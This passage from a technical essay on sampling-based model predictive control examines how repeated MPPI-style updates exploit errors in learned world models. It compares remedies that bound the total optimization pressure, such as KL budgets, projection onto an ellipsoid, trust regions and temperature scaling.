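| 0 | 0 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.50σ | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2.25σ | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2.63σ | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2.95σ | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Limit | 3σ | 0 | 0.50 |

The predicted and true costs both fall for the first two updates. After that, the predicted cost keeps falling while the true cost rises. Even at the limit, the plan's true cost is a quarter of its starting value, so optimizing a mildly wrong model too hard can still be better than not planning.

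In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar pattern. They used a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), a world model that predicts a compact representation of the future instead of an image of it. The task was to steer a simulated four-legged "ant" through a maze towards a goal image. The planner used gradient descent, not MPPI, to improve action sequences that started out random.

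One experiment isolated the effect of repetition by freezing the model, saving 720 states and running the planner from each one for 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps. The resulting plans were then executed from the same states. The average real distance to the subgoal (a squared distance in the model's representation) fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten steps, and was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. By 90 steps, the gap between real and predicted distance had grown from 8.6 to 16.7, with the model predicting a distance of only 6.7.

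Long optimization also produced plans that the model could not rank accurately. When Liu and colleagues executed eight optimized plans from the same state, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was −0.03, compared with 0.41 for eight action sequences from the training data. This is partly a selection effect, because the optimized plans all have low predicted costs, and the differences between those costs are largely model error.

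A simpler planner did better on the same 720 states. Liu and colleagues trained a generator to propose action sequences suited to the goal, drew 100 proposals and executed the one that the frozen model scored best. The average real distance was 20.2, lower than at any number of gradient steps. Choosing one of 100 draws shifts the distribution of chosen sequences at most 3.6 nats from the generator's, by the best-of-N formula given earlier. The generator also provides a much better starting point than random noise, so the result reflects both that starting point and the limited search.

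A smaller experiment, in *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026), varied the planning effort at a single decision. It used PushT, a simulated task in which a pusher has to move a T-shaped block into position. The planner was a small neural network trained to improve plans using gradients. In each of 16 cases, it made 4, 8 or 12 updates at one decision, starting from the same history each time, and 8 updates at every later decision. It succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 cases respectively.

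Both losses came from the same scene. In one, the predicted cost fell from 19.7 to 10.3 when updates rose from four to eight, but the task failed. In the other, the predicted cost fell from 21.7 to 7.5 at 12 updates, and the task also failed. No failing case became a success. The design is good, but two losses in one scene could easily be chance.

These learned models mispredicted the effects of actions. A learned cost can also become less accurate when it is applied to predicted states. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a network that estimates how many video frames separate a state from the goal. With one published world model, the network's average error rose from 10.4 frames on real states to 18.0 on the model's predictions of the same states. With a more accurate world model, the error rose by only 3%. No planner had selected these states, so the figures exclude any further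 error from optimization.

### Errors that stay the same from one update to the next

*Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (Song and Lee, 2026) reports the closest test of repetition with an MPPI-type planner. Song and Lee took trained TD-MPC2 world models and stored the numbers inside the networks with only a few bits each, which reduces computation but adds rounding errors. They planned with TD-MPC2's usual hybrid of MPPI and elite selection.

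Ordinary rounding always gives the same result for the same input. If it makes a bad action sequence look good, it does so at every update. Song and Lee compared ordinary rounding with random rounding, which goes up or down by chance and is correct on average. With random rounding, they could control how long an error lasted and whether all the candidate sequences shared it, without changing its typical size.

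The results below cover 19 combinations of task and bit width in which ordinary rounding clearly did harm. The tasks are simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Losses are relative to the same planner with unrounded numbers.

| Rounding error | Average loss of success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding | 44.6 |
| Random, shared, fixed for an episode | 50.1 |
| Random, shared, fixed for one control step | 34.9 |
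| Random, separate for each candidate, always redrawn | 29.2 |
| Random, shared, always redrawn | 4.0 |

When each candidate has its own random error, the planner tends to pick candidates whose errors happen to be favourable. An error shared by all candidates affects the comparison between them less, and redrawing it between updates prevents the planner from moving towards the same false optimum every time.

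The one-step prediction error did not reliably indicate how much performance would drop. On one pick-and-place task, performance fell 37.8 points with ordinary rounding, which had an error of 0.22, but only 7.8 points with shared, redrawn rounding, which had a larger error of 0.39.

Song and Lee also varied the number of updates. With one update, redrawn errors did as much damage as ordinary rounding. With 12, the loss from redrawn errors was 0–11%, while the loss from ordinary rounding stayed at 43–47%. The extra updates averaged away the changing errors but not the fixed error from ordinary rounding. The damage from ordinary rounding didn't grow with more updates, which would be expected if more updates simply meant more exploitation of the error.

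In a separate measurement, Song and Lee tested whether the planner moves towards persistent errors. They compared each candidate's predicted return with and without rounding, and tracked the average error across all candidates from the first update to the last. With ordinary rounding, the candidates moved towards sequences whose predicted return the error raised in all four tasks. Redrawing the shared error removed at least 76% of this drift. Holding the same random error fixed restored 70–130% of it in the three TD-MPC2 tasks.

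Using more samples worsened results in three of the four tasks. With the number of elites held constant, adding candidates increased both the damage and how much the chosen plan benefited from the error.

An error that lasted a whole episode lowered the score by 15 points more than one that changed at each control step. The warm start may explain this, because a plan carried over from the previous step can keep moving toward the same false optimum. But an error that lasts a whole episode also biases all the executed actions in the same direction, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

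The ordinary mistakes of a learned model persist in the same way as rounding errors, since a fixed network always gives the same prediction for the same state and actions, though they may have a different structure. The findings were also weaker outside Meta-World. On tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which mostly involve simulated movement, redrawn errors removed at least half of the damage in only 5 of 12 combinations, and in one they did more harm than ordinary rounding. Song and Lee had fixed their hypotheses in advance, and they report that three of the original ones failed outright and others held for only some of the models or tasks.

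### Planning with a learned value function

TD-MPC2 plans with six iterated updates. According to *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, it outperformed SAC, which learns a policy without a model, and DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a learned model. But these methods differ in many ways besides the planner, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of the six updates.

The planner looks only three steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of all later reward, called the value. The value makes up most of the score. If the reward is constant and the discount factor is the 0.99 that *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) lists for this type of planner, the value contributes 97% of the predicted return and the three planned steps contribute 3%.

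In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that TD-MPC2 can enormously overestimate this value. They compared its estimates with the average return over 100 episodes of following the learned policy, which proposes some of the planner's candidates.

| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
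| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch during training. The planner chooses the robot's actions, so the stored data describe the planner's behaviour, but the value function is supposed to predict what would happen under the policy. It therefore has to evaluate actions that the policy would choose and the planner would not, and there are few data to correct its errors on them. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes the same division in a later system, where MPPI selects the recorded actions and the policy supplies the actions used in the value targets.

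Looking ahead makes the planner only slightly less sensitive to errors in the value function. The guaranteed reduction under Lin and colleagues' formula is about 2% for a three-step horizon (a factor of 0.99²). They also prove a bound that allows the gap between planner and policy to grow from one training round to the next, but they call the bound quite loose.

This feedback loop occurs during training and is separate from the effect of iterating within a control step. In principle, a planner that moves further from the policy creates a larger mismatch. Lin and colleagues didn't vary the number of updates to test this. *Dream-MPC* (2026) notes that TD-MPC2 adds two updates by default when there are 20 or more action dimensions. If Lin and colleagues kept that default, the tasks with the largest overestimates, which were also harder, used more updates.

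The measured overestimate also concerns the policy's value, not the difference between what the planner predicted and what it achieved. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) comes closer to that comparison. It found that learned dynamics models often overestimated the reward during planning, whereas the true model did not. The problem was worst near abrupt changes in the dynamics. As in the rounding experiments, average prediction error was a poor guide to how well planning worked.

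### When the planner hasn't searched enough

Planners can fail with learned models for reasons other than too much optimization. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) examined failures of the cross-entropy method on DINO-WM, a world model built on pretrained image features. It used each task's known solution to check whether the planner had missed a plan that its own cost function scored better.

In 17 of 20 failures of the standard planner, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 candidates recorded from the first, middle and last of the planner's 30 iterations. On the official evaluation tasks, the same was true in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with a second model. In these cases, the planner had converged on a region that was poor even under the predicted cost it was minimizing.

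More iterations probably wouldn't have helped, because the method narrows its noise as it goes and had already settled. A wider search might have found the working plans, but these tests can't rule out that it would also have found a plan that scored even better and didn't work.

Liu and colleagues saw signs of both problems. Their gradient planner solved 72% of 50 maze tasks on average, but three runs with different random starts solved 92% between them, so individual runs missed solutions that the model could support. Using 500 starting sequences instead of 100 at the planner's lowest level didn't help; the average success rate was 70%.

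If the candidates come from a good policy, a few may be enough. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a vision-language-action model (a robot policy that takes images and instructions) proposed actions, and a world model chose among them. On seven tasks, success stopped improving beyond 16 proposals. Choosing the best of 16 draws gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the policy is at most 1.8 nats. This is one of the few results that relate performance to a known limit on optimization pressure, although it involves a single selection instead of repeated updates.

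Intermediate temperatures also work best. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) varied the MPPI temperature λ from 0.25 to 512 on four tasks, with 128 samples and 30 iterations. Very low values made the updates erratic, and very high ones gave poor candidates too much influence. The chosen temperatures ranged from 4 to 128, depending on the task, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the costs.

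Poor results at low temperature could come from too few effective samples or from the planner exploiting errors in the model. A temperature sweep that records only success can't separate the two causes. Repeating the sweep with many more samples would help, because that should reduce the sampling problem but not the exploitation.

### The measurement that is missing

None of these experiments measured how far a running MPPI controller moved from a fixed base distribution as the number of updates K increased. Song and Lee tracked the planner's movement towards errors, and Liu and colleagues compared predicted and real outcomes, but neither measured a KL divergence. A single simulation could measure all three.

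1. Choose a base plan U₀ for each state, such as zero input or the output of a cautious controller, and keep Σ constant.
2. Save several hundred states from normal operation. From each one, run the planner with K = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, using both the true dynamics and a learned model.
3. Record the predicted cost, and the divergence from the base, ½(U − U₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(U − U₀).
4. Execute each plan from the saved state and record the true cost.
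5. Repeat with a constant total number of samples, so that K = 16 uses a sixteenth as many per update.
6. Repeat with the full correction term, and then in a running controller with warm and cold starts.

Running the planner with and without the correction term is a useful check on whether repeated updates add up. In the quadratic example with hσ² = λ and an optimum 3σ from the base, the KL divergence from the base without the correction should be 1.1 nats after one update, 2.5 after two and 4.4 after six. With the full correction, it should stay at 1.1.

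Sampling error would inflate the measured divergence by roughly d/(2n) nats per update, where d is the number of dimensions in the plan and n is the effective sample size of the weighted average. For d = 200 and n = 100, this is 1 nat. To remove this bias, one could run two copies of the planner from the same state with independent samples and replace the squared displacement with the product of their displacements, so that the random errors cancel on average.

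The most informative comparison would be between one update at a low temperature and several at a higher temperature, with both ending at the same KL divergence from the base. If their true costs agree, the result depends on the total divergence and not on how many updates produced it. If they differ, repetition has an effect of its own that a limit on KL divergence would not account for.

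## Ways to keep the total pressure bounded

Repeated updates stay near a base distribution if the base stays fixed, or if the designer counts the updates and weakens each one accordingly. Limiting the size of each update without counting them steadies the controller, but repeated updates can still reach the same optimum.

The table shows the effect of four remedies on the quadratic example with hσ² = λ and an optimum 3σ from the base. It gives the KL divergence of the sampling Gaussian from that base in nats, calculated with exact expectations. All rows use α = 1 except the second.

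| Controller | After 1 update | After 6 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 | 4.36 | 4.50 |
| Full correction term | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Temperature raised to 6λ | 0.09 | 1.64 | 4.50 |
| Temperature raised to 100λ | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.79 |
| Plan kept within 2 nats of the base | 1.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Each step limited to 0.5σ | 0.13 | 3.78 | 4.50 |

### Keeping the full correction

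With the full correction and constant λ and Σ, every update targets the same tilt of the same base distribution, but the size of that tilt in nats depends on the cost function.

A controller can measure the tilt's divergence from a fixed base as it runs. *Soft MPCritic* uses a zero-input base and keeps the whole correction term, including the constant part that cancels when the weights are normalized. With that part included, the average unnormalized weight is a valid estimate of the free energy relative to the base. The controller can then compute the divergence with the formula from the first section, (F − E[S])/λ, and raise λ if the divergence is too large.

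The correction needs many samples when the plan is far from the base and the cost no longer favors it. Suppose a car leaves a bend and the cost becomes flat. The target returns to the base at once, but the samples are still centered on the old plan. If that plan is s noise standard deviations from the base, N samples are equivalent to about N·exp(−s²) independent draws. For N = 1,200, this is about 441 at s = 1, 22 at s = 2 and less than one at s = 3. Deviations combine across a long plan, so 100 controls that are each 0.3 standard deviations from the base already give s = 3.

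Drawing a tenth of the samples from the base would mostly solve this problem, provided every sample's weight uses the density of the whole mixture. The ratio of base density to sampling density then never exceeds 10, and the 1,200 samples are worth at least 120 draws in the flat case.

### Dividing the pressure among the updates

K exact tilts at temperature Kλ multiply the base distribution by exp(−S/(Kλ)) K times, which equals one tilt at λ. A designer who plans six updates can therefore raise the temperature sixfold.

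MPPI refits a Gaussian after each tilt, so the match is only approximate. For the quadratic cost, K updates at temperature Kλ leave

( Kλ / (Kλ + hσ²) )^K

of the distance to the optimum. With hσ² = λ this is 0.50 for K = 1, 0.40 for K = 6 and 0.37 in the limit of many updates. On a constant slope the match is exact, because each update covers 1/K of the distance that one update at λ would cover.

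Raising the temperature in proportion to the number of updates limits the total pressure less well in steep directions. With hσ² = 10λ, one update at λ leaves 9% of the distance to the minimum, and six updates at 6λ leave 0.3%. For N updates at Nλ, the remaining distance approaches 0.005% as N grows.

There is still a bound for any cost that stays the same between updates, assuming exact expectations. An update at temperature T lowers the free energy by at least T times the KL divergence between successive Gaussians. Over K updates at T = Kλ, these divergences add up to at most (F₀ − S_min)/(Kλ), where F₀ is the free energy at the start and S_min the lowest possible cost. The total divergence from the original base is at most K times their sum, so

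KL ≤ (F₀ − S_min) / λ.

K cancels, and F₀ is at most the average cost under the base. In the table's example, this average gives a limit of 5 nats for any K. The actual value is 1.8 nats when K is 100.

K must include the updates that a control receives in earlier control steps. The driving controller of Williams and colleagues updates each control 100 times before executing it, so it would need a temperature of 1,250 to match a single tilt at its λ of 12.5. The third row of the table shows that raising the temperature only sixfold would leave the controller close to the optimum. The last slot must also be refilled with a fixed value, or K keeps growing.

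The higher temperature spreads the weight over more samples but makes the controls adapt slowly. In a 200-dimensional plan with hσ² = λ in every direction, the effective sample size near the optimum rises from almost nothing at λ to about 1,190 out of 1,200 at 100λ. But if the optimum drifts by δ per control step, a control that goes through 100 updates at 100λ ends up 63δ behind it, and also keeps 37% of its initial distance from the optimum.

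### Projecting the plan back towards the base

A direct way to limit the total is to choose a base plan U₀ and a budget of κ nats, and to keep the plan inside the ellipsoid

(U − U₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (U − U₀) ≤ 2κ.

The left side is twice the KL divergence of the sampling Gaussian from the base. Williams and colleagues use this divergence to derive a control cost, but it works equally well as a constraint. After each update, the controller computes s, the square root of the left side. If s exceeds √(2κ), it replaces the plan with

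U₀ + (√(2κ)/s) · (U − U₀).

The projection takes one matrix-vector product and no extra rollouts. The limit holds for any number of updates and samples and at any temperature. It still holds under warm starting if the controller projects the plan again after the shift. By the bound for shifted Gaussians in the section on KL, if an event has a base probability of one in a billion, a budget of 2 nats keeps its probability below about one in 30,000. The plan also stays inside the ellipsoid, which matters on a machine that executes the mean precisely.

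Inside the ellipsoid, the controller still optimizes hard. Updating and then projecting is a form of projected gradient descent on the free energy, which falls at every step. If the optimum is only 1σ from the base, a budget of 2 nats doesn't affect the result, whereas the full correction would stop the plan halfway there.

The shape of the ellipsoid depends on Σ. With independent noise, the budget penalizes a long gentle bend far more than a single violent jerk. Time-correlated noise reverses this. If the correlation between controls is 0.95 for neighbouring steps and decays geometrically with distance in time, holding the steering at 1σ for 100 steps uses 1.8 nats of the budget, while a single 5σ jerk uses 244. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions* (Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses correlated noise to get smoother control. The same covariance would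 make the budget a better measure of how unusual a behaviour is.

U₀ must come from a source that doesn't depend on the current plan, such as zero input or a tested controller. The budget applies to each plan separately, but the divergences of successive actions add up. Limiting the divergence over a whole run therefore requires keeping a running total and reducing the allowance as that total grows.

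### Staying close to recorded behaviour

A learned model of past behaviour can also supply the fixed base. In *Model-Based Offline Planning*, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020) train a planner, MBOP, entirely on logs from an existing controller. One set of networks predicts the machine's response, another predicts later reward, and a third imitates the controller. MBOP draws samples by adding noise to the imitated actions, then weights the samples exponentially.

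Weighting samples from a base in this way tilts that base, even though there is no explicit KL penalty. MBOP also mixes a fraction β of the previous plan into each sampled action, so β plays roughly the same role as the base fraction α. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold set β to 0.2 on the tasks in the table below. With one update per control step and hσ² = λ for the noise that remains after mixing, the plan would settle 56% of the way to the optimum, compared with 50% after a single tilt. In most of their other tasks β is zero, so tilts don't accumulate through the carried plan.

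The table shows the average return on three simulated tasks. Its last column replaces the imitated behaviour with a plain Gaussian.

| Task and recorded steps | Imitation alone | MBOP | MBOP without imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 5,000 | 229 | 803 | 606 |
| Cart-pole, 500,000 | 612 | 846 | 841 |
| Quadruped, 5,000 | 796 | 974 | 562 |
| Quadruped, 500,000 | 973 | 995 | 994 |
| Walker, 50,000 | 616 | 775 | 87 |
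| Walker, 5,000,000 | 760 | 909 | 784 |

The behaviour model helped most when data were scarce, and with 500,000 steps it made almost no difference on the cart-pole and the quadruped. One likely reason is that more data made the dynamics model accurate further from the recorded behaviour. Planning also improved on imitation in every row, so optimization was still useful with a fixed base.

In a second set of tasks, the return often collapsed when the behaviour model was removed, but some of those comparisons are not very informative. On one hopping task, the return fell from 1,577 to 125. Both versions used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and carried nothing over from the previous plan, so the version without the behaviour model could barely move away from its Gaussian's centre.

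A poor base can lower the planner's return. On data from a two-legged walker acting at random, MBOP's average return was 371 with the behaviour model and 485 without it, although returns varied widely between runs. In *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2021) argue that MBOP stays too close to the recorded behaviour. Their planner, MOPP, samples more widely around that behaviour and uses a learned value function to pick promising actions. It then discards trajectories on which several learned dynamics models disagree, unless this would leave too few to plan with.

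On recordings from a half-trained walker, MOPP scored 81 and MBOP 41, where 100 matches an expert policy. On a mixture of expert and half-trained hopping, MOPP scored 95 and MBOP 55, but on half-trained hopping alone, MOPP scored 32 and MBOP 49. The planners also use different network designs, so the gains don't come only from wider sampling. In a separate test on one walking task, Zhan and colleagues found that moderately wide sampling helped but very wide sampling hurt.

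Pruning limits disagreement between models rather than distance. It allows large departures where the models agree, and it addresses the danger more directly if that danger is model error. But it misses errors that all the models share, and it doesn't protect against a wrong reward.

TD-MPC2's successors mostly adjust the policy instead of restraining the planner. Lin and colleagues argue that tying the planner to the policy harms exploration and data efficiency, and note that an earlier method of this kind did not match the original TD-MPC. They instead pull the learned policy towards the planner's stored actions. *Beyond Policy Alignment* does this too, with a training objective that penalizes policy actions that are unlikely under the stored planner distribution. Pulling the policy towards the planner addresses the value errors described in the previous section, but it has the same weakness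 as α = 1 as a limit on optimization pressure. The policy follows the planner during training, so a small gap between them does not show how far both have moved.

### Limiting each update

Trust-region methods limit how far one update can move the sampling distribution from the last one. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues minimize the expected cost subject to a limit of ε nats per update. The solution is the usual exponential tilt, and the controller finds its temperature by solving an optimization problem with at most two unknowns, however long the plan is. On a cart-pole with ordinary random samples, the method raised computing time per control step from 166 to 200 milliseconds.

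With 100 samples and five updates, a limit of 2 nats gave the lowest cost on the cart-pole. Larger limits allowed erratic updates, and smaller ones needed more updates to perform well. In a task where a truck reverses its trailer into place, three updates with the limit achieved a lower cost than ten updates of an earlier planner from the same researchers, which adjusts the temperature by a rule of thumb.

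So the limit made the planner optimize faster. If the covariance stayed constant, 2 nats would allow a move of 2σ per update, and five updates in the same direction could reach 50 nats. Walker and colleagues also refit the variances, and they offer an optional lower limit on the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. In one test with 100 updates and a distant starting point, the noise collapsed before the plan reached the optimum unless the entropy limit kept it wide. A safeguard that keeps the search broad can therefore increase the total pressure.

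Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization*, adapt a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, to MPPI. Their controller simulates 1,024 trajectories once and then makes 100 small gradient steps with the same results. Each trajectory has an advantage,

A = exp((F − S)/λ) − 1,

which is positive if its cost S is below the current free energy F. The gradient steps raise the density of trajectories with positive advantage and lower the density of the others. For each trajectory, r is the ratio of its new density to its density when the controller drew it. Clipping removes any further gain once r passes 1 + ε for a good trajectory or 1 − ε for a bad one.

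As Wang and colleagues note, clipping doesn't explicitly constrain the ratio. Once a trajectory's ratio passes the threshold, that trajectory stops influencing the update, but nothing brings its ratio back down, and other trajectories can still raise it. Their second version adds a penalty proportional to (r − 1)², which moves the ratio back toward 1. Both versions still measure the ratio against the previous distribution, which changes at every control step. Even if each update kept every ratio below 1.9, the value of 1 + ε in their experiments, ten updates could make a trajectory over 600 times as likely as under the original base distribution.

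They prove that the clipped version converges when expectations are exact and the covariance is constant. The free energy falls at every update and its gradient goes to zero, so the plan approaches the same kind of stationary point as it does under plain MPPI.

The experiments confirm that reusing samples gets more optimization out of each simulation:

| Method | Quadruped speed (target 1.5 m/s) | Time per update | Quadrotor error | Time per update |
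|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 1.01 m/s | 32 ms | 12.9 cm | 19 ms |
| DIAL-MPC, five rounds of sampling | 1.32 m/s | 137 ms | 8.7 cm | 81 ms |
| Clipped ratio | 1.29 m/s | 33 ms | 10.1 cm | 22 ms |
| Penalized ratio | 1.28 m/s | 33 ms | 8.5 cm | 22 ms |

A limit per update can bound the total if the designer also limits the number of updates. To stay within κ nats after k updates, each update may use κ/k² nats. For 2 nats and 100 updates, each may use 0.0002 nats, which is a step of 0.02σ. A control that has moved 1σ in the wrong direction over 50 updates would need the other 50 to return to where it started. The ellipsoid allows the same total but lets the plan cross the ellipsoid in a single update.

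### Executing a draw from the tilt

A sample from a tilt of a fixed base can have a quantilizer-style guarantee that the tilt's mean lacks. Honda notes that drawing from the tilt directly is difficult. A simple approximation is to pick one of the N samples at random, with probability equal to its weight, and execute its first control. The distribution of the chosen sample approaches the tilt as N grows. If all the samples come from the fixed base, the factor-of-N bound for the best of N draws also applies to the chosen sample.

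The extra computation is negligible, but the control is noisier. In the quadratic example with hσ² = λ, the tilted distribution has variance σ²/2, so for each control, the expected cost of a draw is λ/4 higher than the cost of the mean. The guarantee also requires sampling from the base distribution instead of around the current plan, which wastes most samples when good plans are far from the base.

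Drawing one sequence avoids averaging two good routes into a bad one, but a new draw at every control step may switch routes. With two equally good gaps and a fixed base halfway between them, five draws in a row fall on the same side only one time in 16. The robot would weave towards the obstacle unless it followed one drawn sequence for several steps.

*Sampling-Based Control via Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport* (Pacelli, Ratheesh and Theodorou, 2026) keeps several candidate plans to avoid this kind of averaging. The method moves each candidate towards low-cost samples near it, so candidates on different sides of an obstacle can stay apart, and executes the first control of the lowest-cost candidate. With only one candidate, the update reduces to MPPI's weighted average. Keeping several candidates solves the averaging problem but doesn't bound the total pressure, because each candidate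 moves repeatedly and the controller then selects the lowest-cost one.

### The case against a bound

Most control engineers design the cost function to describe the task, check the model against the machine, and judge a planner by how close it gets to the optimum. For them, stopping at 2σ when the optimum is at 3σ is an error, and it adds λ/2 to the cost in the quadratic example. The quadruped in the table above walked at two-thirds of the requested speed under plain MPPI, and the methods that moved the plan further came much closer to it.

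Penalizing a known danger during planning is also more direct than setting a KL budget. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold used such a penalty to keep a cart on one half of its track, with no retraining and little loss of performance. The same approach kept a walking robot below a height limit about 80% of the time.

If the base is poor, as zero thrust is for a hovering drone, a bound can reduce performance without making the machine safer. A tested controller is a much better base, but someone has to build it, and it must work in the situations where the planner will run.

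The argument for a bound therefore depends on model errors that nobody has anticipated. Suppose the budget stops the plan at 2σ, the predicted optimum is at 3σ, and the model has probability p of having missed a hazard at 3σ that would add 100λ to the cost. The bound raises the cost by λ/2 when the model is right and lowers it by about 100λ when the model is wrong, so it lowers the expected cost if p is above about 1 in 200. If the model's only likely mistake is to put the optimum at 3σ instead of 2σ, the bound lowers the cost by just λ/2 when the model is wrong, and the mistake would have to be more likely than not for the bound to help.
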